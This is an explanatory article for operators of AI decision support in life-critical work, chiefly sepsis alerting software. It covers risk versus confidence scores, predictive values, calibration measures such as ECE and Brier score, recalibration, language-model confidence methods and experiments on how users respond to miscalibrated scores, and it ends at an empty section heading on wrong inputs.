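# Confidence scores and error signals for people who work with AI in life-critical settings

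## What confidence scores, alerts and error reports tell an operator

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can advise people who make life-critical decisions, such as nurses watching for infection, radiologists reading scans, pilots and air traffic controllers. The operator is the person who receives the system's output and is responsible for the decision. Along with its main output, a system can indicate how far to trust that output, warn the operator about the current case, or report that an input is faulty. These messages tend to look alike on a screen, where each may be a number or a coloured flag, but they mean different things.

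A nurse in an emergency department opens the chart of a 70-year-old man who came in weak and confused. Software in the hospital's record system checks him every hour for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and responds best to early treatment. If the chart shows that he is at high risk of sepsis within the next four hours, the nurse calls a doctor. If it shows that the software has no reliable estimate for him, because he resembles few of the patients in its training data, she examines him herself instead of relying on the software. If it shows that his recorded temperature, 73 °C, cannot be right, she takes his temperature again. If the chart shows only a red flag, she cannot tell which of these to do.

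The scene is invented, but similar software exists. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a model that went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. Every hour it computes a patient's risk of sepsis within the next four hours. If the risk is high enough, an alert with the main reasons appears when the nurse opens the chart. She can reply that she suspects no infection, that treatment or workup is in progress, or that she will notify the doctor at once. COMPOSER can also return "indeterminate" when a patient's data differ too much from the data used to build the model. In the original tests, reported in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021), it did so in roughly 20% of the time windows for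 patients without sepsis and 8% of those for patients with it.

### Four kinds of message

A risk score is an estimate of how likely an event is, such as sepsis within four hours. A confidence score is the system's estimate of how likely its own output is to be correct in this case. People confuse the two because both are percentages, and for a yes-or-no output one can be calculated from the other. If the risk of sepsis is 5% and the output is "no sepsis", the confidence in that output is 95%. But suppose the hospital sets alerts to trigger at a risk of 20% or more. A patient at that threshold triggers an alert but has only a one in five chance of sepsis. The software is working as intended, because a hospital that considers a missed case worse than an unnecessary check would choose a low threshold. A nurse who takes the alert to mean that sepsis is more likely than not has misread it.

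Risk estimates also vary in how certain they are. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with CRASH, a calculator for patients with head injuries. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Every value in that interval means high risk, so the clinician's decision hardly depends on which one is true. The same 59% could have an interval from 8.1% to 89.1%, which would give the clinician very little guidance. The interval reflects how much the estimate would change if the developers had built the model on a different sample of patients. Most clinical models give only the estimate, without an interval.

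An alert warns the operator of a possible danger or mistake in the case at hand. In the sepsis example, the software interrupts the nurse when a patient's risk score is above a threshold. This loses information, since a score just above the threshold sets off the same alert as one far above it.

An error report indicates that an input or the system itself is faulty, so the output is missing or should not be used as usual. A nurse needs to respond very differently to a broken thermometer than to a feverish patient, but engineers do not always distinguish error reports from alerts. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* quotes a definition of an alarm that covers equipment malfunction, process deviation and any "abnormal condition requiring a response".

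The absence of an error report can also mislead. The Epic Sepsis Model version 2, which its vendor says 95 American health care organisations use, cannot give accurate scores in the first hour of a visit if the patient's blood count is not back yet. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, fell into this gap. Unless a message marks the gap, an operator cannot tell an hour without a usable score from an hour at low risk.

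### How often an alert is true

An alert's usefulness depends on four quantities. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who do not trigger one. The base rate, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of all patients who have the condition. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true, which is what the nurse needs to know when an alert appears.

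Suppose 1,000 patients come through the emergency department and 50 of them have or will soon have sepsis, a base rate of 5%. The software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 83%. Of the 50 patients with sepsis, 40 trigger an alert and 10 do not. Of the 950 without it, 17% trigger an alert anyway, which is about 162 people. The staff therefore see about 202 alerts, 40 of them true: about one in five. As a formula:

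positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Now move the same software to a place where only 1% of patients have sepsis.

| Per 1,000 patients | Base rate 5% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 50 | 10 |
| True alerts | 40 | 8 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 2 |
| False alerts | about 162 | about 168 |
| Positive predictive value | about 20% | about 4.5% |
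| Sepsis among patients with no alert | about 1 in 80 | about 1 in 410 |

The software has not changed at all, and an alert that was true one time in five is now true one time in 22. Silence, meanwhile, has become more trustworthy. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives the general rule: as a disease gets rarer, a positive result means less and a negative result means more. (It adds that sensitivity and specificity can themselves shift somewhat with prevalence, so the table is a simplification.)

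These numbers are close to what hospitals get. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, where sepsis occurred in 2.2% to 7.1% of them. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, they measured specificities of 83% to 96% and positive predictive values of 13% to 26%. Boussina and colleagues set COMPOSER's threshold at 80% sensitivity, which had given a positive predictive value of 20.1% in earlier tests. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports a much wider range of positive predictive values across published emergency-department alerts, from 5.8% to 54%. One true alert in five is a reasonable expectation for a sepsis system that is working properly, and it may well be worthwhile if each check takes two minutes and the true alert saves a life.

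Operators are unlikely to work this out for themselves. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight such problems, stating the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity in each. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of answers were wrong. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students, although specialists and senior physicians did better than residents. Participants also rated how certain they were, and on average confident wrong answers outweighed confident right ones. The sample is small, and the problems used percentages, which people find harder than counts of patients, but the result fits decades of earlier work. A typical mistake is to confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value. In the example, a nurse who made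 this mistake would read "80% sensitivity" as an 80% chance that the man has sepsis, which is four times the true figure.

### Calibration and discrimination

When the system shows a percentage and not just a flag, there are two separate ways for the percentage to be good. Discrimination is how well the score separates cases with the event from cases without it, or correct outputs from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC: the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients with a stated risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should have the event. Of the outputs with a confidence score of 80%, about 80% should be correct. (A reliability diagram plots the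 one against the other.)

A score can rank patients well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives the example of a model that predicts a risk of 7% for one patient and 1% for another, where the observed risks are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the two patients correctly, but each prediction is a tenth of the observed risk. Conversely, if the sepsis software showed 5% for all 1,000 patients, it would be perfectly calibrated overall but would not help the nurse decide whom to see first.

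*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two British models of ten-year heart disease risk on 2 million patients. The AUCs were practically equal, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham 206. A buyer who compared the models by AUC alone would therefore pick NICE Framingham, which would send almost twice as many men for treatment. Differences in base rate are also a common cause of miscalibration, because a model from a hospital where a disease is frequent may overstate the risk in a hospital where it is rare. Developers nonetheless report discrimination far more often than calibration.

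### What operators do with the signal

A well-calibrated score or well-chosen threshold has no effect until someone acts on it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, distinguish between compliance, which means acting when the system raises an alert, and reliance, which means not acting or checking when the system is silent. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, favour these terms because they refer only to observable behaviour. They consider trust a poor substitute because some people report high trust in a machine and then switch to manual control, while others report low trust and follow the machine anyway, particularly when they are busy.

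In the 1,000-patient example, compliance concerns the 202 alerts and reliance concerns the 798 patients without one. A nurse who starts sepsis treatment after every alert without checking is over-compliant, and about 162 people get treatment they do not need. A nurse who never looks at the 798 because no alert has appeared is over-reliant, and 10 people with sepsis wait for treatment. A nurse who checks all 798 as carefully as if the software did not exist is under-reliant, and she has less time for everyone. Outside research on alarms, writers often use over-reliance more loosely to mean accepting any wrong output, and under-reliance to mean rejecting any right one. These looser meanings suit systems that give advice in every case. False alerts tend to reduce compliance and missed events tend to reduce reliance, so a designer who trades one kind of error for the other also changes the operator's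 habits.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against other available evidence. A nurse shows it by trusting a low risk score even though the man in the emergency department looks grey and is breathing fast. Experiments have measured how often people do this. Shashikumar and colleagues describe one way a sepsis model could encourage it. If many of a patient's measurements are missing and he shows no obvious signs, the score may be low only because the model lacks data, and it may falsely reassure staff. A message that the data are incomplete addresses that cause directly, while telling the nurse to stay vigilant is a weak remedy.

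### Life-critical work and the conditions for a useful signal

Life-critical work differs from other work partly because there is little time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. According to the law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA's position is that clinicians may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation independently when the decision is time-critical. Software for time-critical decisions remains subject to regulation as a medical device, but the guidance does not specify which decisions count as time-critical. Another law firm, AGG, notes in *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* that the FDA singles out time-sensitive situations when it warns of automation bias.

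The dangerous events are also rare, and missing one does far more harm than a false alert. Designers therefore set thresholds very low so that few critical events are missed, which *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls the fail-safe approach. Most alarms then turn out to be false. Finally, a particular person is held responsible for the outcome. *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice* reports that clinicians expect to be personally liable if they know of a risk and do not act on it quickly enough. The operator gets mostly false alerts, has little time to check them, and cannot safely ignore any.

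A signal is interpretable to an operator if she knows what it refers to, if it is right as often as its stated figure implies, and if it points to something she can do. Any of these conditions can fail in a system that works well by the usual technical measures.

To understand an alert, an operator has to know what time span it covers. At Oregon Health & Science University, one of the sites in the study by Wong and colleagues, staff would have to look into 4 alerts for each true one if "true" meant sepsis at any point in the hospital stay, and 60 if it meant sepsis within four hours. The model and the threshold are the same in both counts. A nurse who sees "sepsis risk" with no time span cannot know which of these rates applies.

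A probability score is calibrated if the system is right as often as the score implies. For an alert without a score, the equivalent figure is the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) that the operator has learned to expect from training or experience. A score that looks like a probability can mislead operators if its meaning varies between sites. The Epic model scores patients from 0 to 100, and the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. With those thresholds, a score of 30 would raise an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Each site had tuned the model on its own patients, so some difference is to be expected, but a nurse who moved from one to the other would have to relearn what the scores mean.

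The last condition, that the signal points to something the operator can do, may be the hardest to meet. COMPOSER's "indeterminate" result cut false alarms considerably, yet Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggest splitting the category by cause, so that many missing values, for instance, would prompt an order for more laboratory tests. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later San Diego system that handles uncertainty differently. When COMPOSER's risk score falls in a range where alerts are seldom correct, a language model evaluates 19 possible diagnoses, including sepsis and conditions that resemble it, before anyone asks the nurse to act.

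## Defining a confidence score and matching it to observed error rates

### What the number refers to

Suppose the chart of the man in the emergency department shows "sepsis 70%". The nurse has to know what the 70% is a percentage of before she can act on it.

If the figure is a risk score, about 70 of 100 patients like him will have sepsis within the time window, and she should call the doctor. If it is a confidence score for the label "sepsis", about 70 of every 100 such labels are correct. The two are equivalent only if they refer to the same event in the same window. If the developers counted a label as correct whenever sepsis occurred at any time during the stay, she can't use the figure to judge his risk over the next four hours, as the two counts from Oregon showed.

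The 70% could also be the software's overall accuracy, the share of all its outputs that are correct. It would then be the same for every patient and contain no information about this one. If only one in five alerts like his is correct, a nurse who reads 70% as his risk overestimates it more than threefold. Overall accuracy can also be high when software is useless. If 5% of patients have sepsis, software that never raised an alert would be right 95% of the time.

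The number could also be a rank, meaning that 70% of patients have lower scores than he does. His risk may then be well under 5%, because most of the risk lies with the few patients at the top. A nurse who reads the rank as a probability will treat a man who is probably fine. The opposite mistake is worse, because a nurse who reads a 70% risk as a rank will assume that nearly a third of the department is ahead of him and leave him waiting.

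Developers can prevent these misreadings by specifying the event, the time window, the population and the action before they compute anything. For the sepsis software, a full definition might be: "Of 100 adults in this emergency department with this score, about 70 will meet the hospital's criteria for sepsis within four hours. Call a doctor now." The population matters because a figure from intensive care does not carry over to the emergency department. The action determines what counts as an error. An alert for a patient who turns out to have a different serious infection may be a false alarm if the score is meant to start sepsis treatment, but it is hardly one if the score is meant to prompt a blood test.

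### Which figures to give for an alert

Even a detector that only raises an alert or stays silent has several valid success rates. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport scanner that detects 95% of threats and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of the scanner's alarms are true, for the same reason that most of the sepsis alerts were false.

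They then tested which of these rates people can use. Sixty university students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while an automated detector searched drone photographs for a person. The students could check the photographs themselves, but only by leaving the joystick task, and each switch between displays took half a second. Each student did 50 ten-second trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one. About 30% of trials contained a threat. One group learned each detector's overall success rate, another its predictive values, and another its hit rate and correct-rejection rate (sensitivity and specificity).

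| Figure | How to calculate it | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | correct outputs ÷ all trials | 74% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | true alerts ÷ all alerts | 54% | 78% |
| Negative predictive value | correct silences ÷ all silences | 92% | 97% |
| Hit rate | true alerts ÷ all threats | 87% | 93% |
| Correct-rejection rate | correct silences ÷ all trials without a threat | 69% | 89% |

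The groups differed most in what they did when the detector was silent. With the less reliable detector, participants who knew the predictive values accepted the silence without checking 84% of the time, compared with 47% for those who knew the overall success rate and 38% for those who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates. With the more reliable detector, the figures were 91%, 80% and 60%. Unnecessary checks hurt performance on the joystick task, so the group with hit and correct-rejection rates had the lowest total scores. It averaged 9.9 and 11.4 points out of 15 with the two detectors, against 11.0 and 12.2 for the group with predictive values. The group with the overall success rate scored almost as well as the group with predictive values. Trust, compliance with alerts and success at finding threats did not differ significantly between groups.

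The negative predictive value is a questionable standard for how often people should rely on an alert's silence, although Du and colleagues treat it as the ideal rate. By that standard, someone with a 97% value should accept 97% of silences, but the silent trials all look alike, so a participant cannot pick out the 3% that deserve a check. Whether to check any of them depends on how much harm a miss does compared with the effort of checking. A miss in the experiment lost a participant at most five points, but a miss on a ward can kill a patient, so a nurse who accepted 91% of silences might be relying on the software too much. The experiment does show that people adjust their checking to predictive values and have trouble deriving them from sensitivity and specificity, especially as Du and colleagues did not give them the base rate. Vendors usually supply only sensitivity and specificity,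 so a hospital that introduces an alert should tell staff how often an alert is true there and how often silence is wrong.

### Measuring calibration

A confidence score gives a separate figure for each case, whereas a predictive value is one figure for all alerts. Developers therefore have to compare confidence scores with outcomes at every level of the scale.

To compare confidence scores with observed error rates, evaluators need cases with known outcomes that were not used to build the system. They sort the cases into groups, or bins, with similar scores. For each bin, they calculate the average score and the share of outputs that were correct. A reliability diagram plots the average score on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. If the system is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it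 show underconfidence.

Suppose a system gave 100 outputs a confidence of 0.9 and 80 of them were right, and gave another 100 a confidence of 0.6 and 58 of them were right. Both points lie below the diagonal, the first by 0.10 and the second by 0.02. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share correct − average confidence|

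In the example, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06, so the stated confidence is off by six percentage points on average. Five of those six points come from the outputs with a confidence of 0.9, which an operator is least likely to check. The ECE alone does not show where the error is concentrated or whether the system is overconfident or underconfident.

The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If 70 of the outputs with a confidence of 0.6 had been right, the ECE would be 0.10, since the system would be underconfident by ten points in that bin and overconfident by ten in the other. Someone who put all 200 cases into a single bin would find an average confidence of 0.75 and 75% correct, and report an error of zero. Small bins, however, can show gaps that are due only to chance. With 100 cases in a bin, the observed share can easily be eight or ten points off the true one, so the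 gap of 0.02 in the example is not evidence of miscalibration.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the output was right (or the event occurred) and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The Brier score for the 200 cases is 0.207. It would have been 0.202 if the system had given confidences of 0.80 and 0.58, the true shares of right outputs. Perfect calibration improves the score only slightly because most of it comes from the difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones.

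Neither figure replaces a measure of discrimination. A system could give all 200 outputs the same confidence, just as the sepsis software showed 5% for everyone. If that confidence were 0.69, the overall share of outputs that were right, the ECE would be zero but the AUC would be only 0.5.

Brier scores for rare events can be misleading. If 1% of patients have the event, a model that gives every patient the same 1% risk has a Brier score of about 0.01. A model with a score of 0.02 does worse than that, though it may look excellent to a buyer who knows that the scale runs from 0 to 1.

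### Adjusting the scores for each site and group

Developers can often repair poor calibration without rebuilding the system, and a common method is temperature scaling. For a yes-or-no output, they convert each probability p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). They then divide every log-odds value by the same number T, called the temperature, and convert the result back to a probability. They choose the T that makes the scores best fit a set of cases with known outcomes. A T above 1 pulls all scores towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence, and a T below 1 pushes them away from 50%.

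In the example, the best T is about 1.57. A confidence of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20. Dividing by 1.57 gives 1.40, or a probability of 0.80, and a confidence of 0.6 likewise becomes 0.56. The ECE falls from 0.06 to about 0.01. Temperature scaling keeps the cases in the same order, so the AUC does not change. It therefore cannot help a system that fails to separate right outputs from wrong ones.

It also does not correct risks that are all too high or all too low, which is the usual problem when software moves to a hospital with a different base rate. In the earlier example, sepsis software moves from an emergency department where 5% of patients have sepsis to one where 1% do. Suppose patients with sepsis look the same in both departments, and so do patients without it. The odds of sepsis before anyone looks at the patient are about a fifth as high in the second department, and so are the odds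 at every score. A patient there with a stated risk of 20% has a true risk of about 4.6%. To correct this, the developers need to subtract a constant from all log-odds. In practice, they often fit a constant and a multiplier together, using the new hospital's own patients.

Besides having different base rates, hospitals order different tests, record them at different times and apply different criteria for sepsis, so the size of the correction is hard to guess without local data. Someone has to measure calibration at each site, and measure it again later because patients and practice change.

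Within a site, a score that is well calibrated on average can still have large errors for particular groups. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 20% risk of sepsis, and 40 of them develop it. The stated risk matches the overall rate. But if 100 of the patients are on chemotherapy and account for 30 of the cases, the risk is 30% for them and 10% for the others, so the displayed figure is wrong for both groups. Developers can find such errors only in groups they think to examine, and a small group may have too few cases for a reliable estimate. If calibration is unknown for pregnant patients, for example, reporting that is more honest than applying the hospital-wide figure to them.

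### Confidence scores from language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text rather than a risk score, so developers need another way to get a confidence score. They can ask the model for one ("rate your confidence from 0 to 100"), which is called stated confidence. They can also use token probabilities. A model produces text in short pieces, called tokens, and calculates a probability for each possible next token, so developers can look up the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. A third option is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree.

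On multiple-choice medical questions, token probabilities have separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. Every model's typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100, whether the answer was right or wrong. The AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was about 0.5 to 0.7 for stated confidence and 0.70 to 0.87 for token probabilities.

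The best of these models, GPT-4o, illustrates the difference between calibration and discrimination. Its Brier scores were nearly equal, at 0.10 for stated confidence and 0.09 for token probability. Since it answered 89% of the questions correctly, a constant confidence of 89% would also have had a Brier score of about 0.10. But the AUC was 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.87 for token probability. When the token probability was above the best cut-off, 98% of answers were correct, compared with 66% below it. Token probability is therefore useful for deciding which answers to check. But showing a clinician the raw probability would be a mistake, because the cut-off was so close to 1 that it rounds to 100%.

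Newer models state confidence levels that are closer to their actual accuracy. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, most of them from 2025, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 medical specialties. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5, 0.094 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 gave more correct answers than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (90.4% against 88.6%) but was more overconfident. Averaged over the models, the ECE was 0.041 for questions on skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a single figure for all of medicine would mislead users in both fields.

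GPT-5's low ECE does not show that its confidence scores can separate right answers from wrong ones. The model answered 91% of the questions correctly. If it had stated a confidence of 97 every time, its ECE would have been about 0.06, close to what Boie and colleagues measured, but the identical scores would not have helped a clinician find the wrong answers. The more accurate a model is, the easier it is to get a low ECE by always stating high confidence. Each specialty also had only 100 questions, so chance accounts for part of the measured error.

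The methods do worse when the model has no list of five possible answers to choose from, as is the case with real patients. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 methods on open-ended diagnosis with Llama-3.1 and, where the method allowed it, GPT-4.1. The study used three sets of cases and revealed each case in six stages, from a single sentence to the full information. No method did well throughout. One based on the spread of token probabilities had an AUC of 0.77 with Llama-3.1 on cases from licensing examinations but 0.50 on a set of synthetic patients. Stated confidence separated right from wrong diagnoses better than the other methods on two of the sets, but did poorly on the examination cases, where agreement between answers worked best.

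Ren and colleagues describe a case in which token probabilities were misleading. A model gave the incorrect diagnosis "anticholinergic toxicity", which consists of five tokens. It was very unsure about the first token, "Ant", but almost certain about the rest once the first was in place. The average probability was 0.754, which hid the important uncertainty about the first token. More generally, the probability of a word is different from the probability of a disease. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in its subtitle, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". Pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before the test result is known.

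Agreement between answers has a different weakness, which is that it can reflect habits the model learned in training rather than evidence about the patient. If a patient reports only a fever, the cause could be flu, a cold or pneumonia, but a model that has seen flu far more often in its training data may answer "flu" every time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used agreement to estimate the confidence of models including o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on clinical problems, and reports a similar pattern, with the models overconfident despite low accuracy. Repeated sampling also takes time and computing power, which may be a problem when a decision is urgent.

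All of these methods also ignore whether the model has enough information for a diagnosis. If a patient has stomach pain and a fever, a model that answers "food poisoning" may be right, but its confidence should be low because appendicitis fits equally well. Ren and colleagues propose MedConf, which retrieves medical texts on the suggested disease and lists its typical symptoms. The model sorts these into symptoms the patient has, symptoms the patient does not have, and symptoms nobody has asked about, then gives a score based on the sorted list. MedConf did better than the existing methods in their tests, although independent researchers would need to confirm this. The list may be more useful than the score, because a nurse can ask about the symptoms that haven't been checked.

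The evidence outside medicine is no more settled. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that some studies find stated confidence better calibrated, while others favour token probabilities or agreement. It shows that the best-calibrated measure can change with how researchers make the comparison, even when the answers are identical. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) notes that token probabilities become less reliable after the training that adapts a model to human preferences, which nearly all chatbots undergo.

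Further training can improve all three kinds of score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports on a training method called CalibSFT. When the researchers used agreement to choose the answer and averaged the confidence stated with it, the method reduced the ECE from about 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar kinds of questions and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones. Even after training, the error was larger on unfamiliar questions. A hospital that wants to use a language model's confidence score has to test it on the kind of case its staff will see, with the wording and settings they will use.

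### Training a clinical model for calibration

Language models can also read medical notes and produce an ordinary risk score. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the calibration of such scores during training. They started with models that specialise in medical text and trained them on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a large American database of hospital records. They then trained a set of small classifiers on top and averaged their predictions.

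CURA adds two penalties to the usual one for wrong predictions. The first depends on how uncertain the prediction is, on a scale from 0 for a predicted risk of 0% or 100% to 1 for a predicted risk of 50%. It is large for a confident mistake and much smaller for a hesitant one. The second compares each patient with the 100 or 200 most similar patients in the training data. If 10% of them died, it pulls the predicted risk towards 10%, more strongly when the outcomes in the group are more mixed.

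For death within seven days of discharge, CURA reduced the Brier score from 0.032 to 0.015 and increased the AUC from 0.85 to 0.89. The Brier score also fell in the other four tasks, by roughly 20% to 40%. Two standard methods that average many predictions hardly helped. Even with CURA, though, the AUC for death in hospital was only 0.64, so the score still separated patients poorly.

On all five tasks, CURA has a worse Brier score than a model that gives every patient the same risk, equal to the base rate. For example, 0.88% of patients died within seven days, and a model that gave every patient a risk of 0.88% would have a Brier score of about 0.009, compared with CURA's 0.015. CURA ranks patients far better than such a model, so its risk estimates must be badly off in absolute terms. The likely cause is that Wang and colleagues gave extra weight to the rare deaths in training, which tends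 to push all predicted risks up. A simple shift of the log-odds might correct much of this, but they did not include it among the methods they compared with CURA.

They also report a "false reassurance rate", the share of patients with the event for whom the model gave both a low risk and a low uncertainty. CURA had the lowest rate in four of the five tasks. But they calculate the uncertainty from the risk, so it adds no information. With their cut-offs, a patient meets both conditions whenever the predicted risk is below about 1.3%. A model could therefore lower its rate by slightly overstating everyone's risk, without getting any better at distinguishing patients who will have the event from those who won't. An operator who saw this uncertainty displayed separately from the risk would be seeing the same number in another form.

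The tests used past records from a single hospital. Clinicians write discharge summaries at the end of a stay, so the summaries are suitable for predictions about the following week. They are much less suitable for predicting whether a patient will need more than a day in intensive care, because that is already known when the summary is written. CURA shows that training can reduce confident mistakes, but its scores would still need recalibration before a nurse could read them as percentages.

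### How users respond to miscalibrated scores

The available experiments suggest that operators mostly fail to notice and adjust for inaccurate scores, which makes all this work more important.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify photographs as New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw a simulated AI system's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. The suggestions were right 70% of the time in all three groups, but the average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. After ten practice photographs without feedback, only 29% of those with the underconfident system and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the mismatch, and most considered the confidence appropriate.

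It still affected their choices. In the 30 photographs that followed, people with the overconfident system accepted more wrong suggestions than those with the calibrated one (a misuse rate of 41%, against 28%), and people with the underconfident system rejected more correct ones. Participants' accuracy improved over their first choices by 11.9 percentage points with the calibrated system, 7.2 with the overconfident one and 6.5 with the underconfident one. An average error of ten points in the displayed confidence therefore removed around two fifths of the benefit.

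The participants' failure to notice is understandable. In ten cases, a system that is right 70% of the time gets only about one fewer right than a system that is right 80% of the time. Even someone who learned every outcome would need more than 80 cases to distinguish that gap clearly from chance. Nurses may never hear what happened to many of their patients, so it is unreasonable to expect them to discover miscalibration on the job.

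An alternative to recalibration is to tell users that a system is overconfident or underconfident. In a second experiment with another 126 participants, Li and colleagues did this before the practice round and also gave feedback on each practice photograph. About three quarters of participants now recognised the overconfidence or underconfidence. The misuse rate with the overconfident system fell from 41% to 32%, but participants also rejected more correct suggestions, and their accuracy improved by 8.0 points, not significantly more than without the warning. The warning did not help users of the underconfident system either. They could have added ten points to each score, but instead they trusted the suggestions less, although these were as accurate as before. A label such as "this system tends to be overconfident" is therefore a poor substitute for recalibration, which the developers can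 do once for everyone.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found a larger effect, though they tested something slightly different. They had 184 people solve 20 difficult logic puzzles with a simulated AI system that was right half the time and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. In the cases they call calibrated, right answers came with high confidence and wrong ones with low confidence, and participants' accuracy increased by 20 percentage points. In the miscalibrated cases, the labels were reversed and accuracy increased by only 2 points. Participants tended to accept wrong answers labelled high confidence and reject right ones labelled low confidence. They also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice.

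But calibration can only be judged across many cases. A perfectly calibrated system is wrong in one of every five cases where it states 80% confidence, and Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those cases as miscalibrated. They varied something closer to discrimination, which is whether high confidence goes with right answers. Their result shows that people follow the confidence label, so they do better when it separates right answers from wrong ones and worse when it does not. Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

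Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which a system that appeared more confident than it was sometimes improved users' decisions, because people do not respond to probabilities as a statistician would. Exaggerating confidence is still a bad idea in life-critical work, because the right amount of exaggeration would depend on the operator and the task, and a nurse who has to answer for a decision is entitled to the true figure.

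Neither experiment involved professionals, and wrong answers harmed no one. An experienced nurse can also observe the patient's colour and breathing, so she may be harder to mislead than someone guessing about a photograph of a street. But she has less time, and she may use the same software for years and stop questioning its scores. Li and colleagues expect people to decide more cautiously when the stakes are high. The effects could therefore be quite different in size on a ward, but a ten-point error would be just as hard to notice there from a handful of cases, because the difficulty comes from the small number of cases.

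## Detecting and reporting wrong inputs

A confidence score is calculated from the system's inputs, so it applies to the patient those inputs describe. Suppose a man in the emergency department has a temperature of 39.8 °C, but someone types 36.8. The software then estimates the risk for a man without a fever, and the low risk and high confidence it displays may both be correct for such a man.

A faulty reading can even increase a model's confidence. Suppose a simple model gives a sepsis risk of about 5% at 37 °C and adds 0.8 to the log-odds for each further degree. The risk at 39 °C is then about 20%. The impossible temperature in the man's chart, 73 °C, is 36 degrees above normal and adds 28.8 to the log-odds. The model's estimate of the chance that he does not have sepsis is then about one in 160 billion. Temperature scaling with the T of 1.57 from the earlier example would change that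 to one in 14 million, which is no more useful to the nurse.

A well-calibrated system can still give an absurd score when an input is wrong. A few mistyped temperatures among thousands of test patients barely change the reliability diagram, even if the resulting scores are far off. The system therefore has to check its inputs separately and show a distinct message when a check fails.

### Kinds of wrong input

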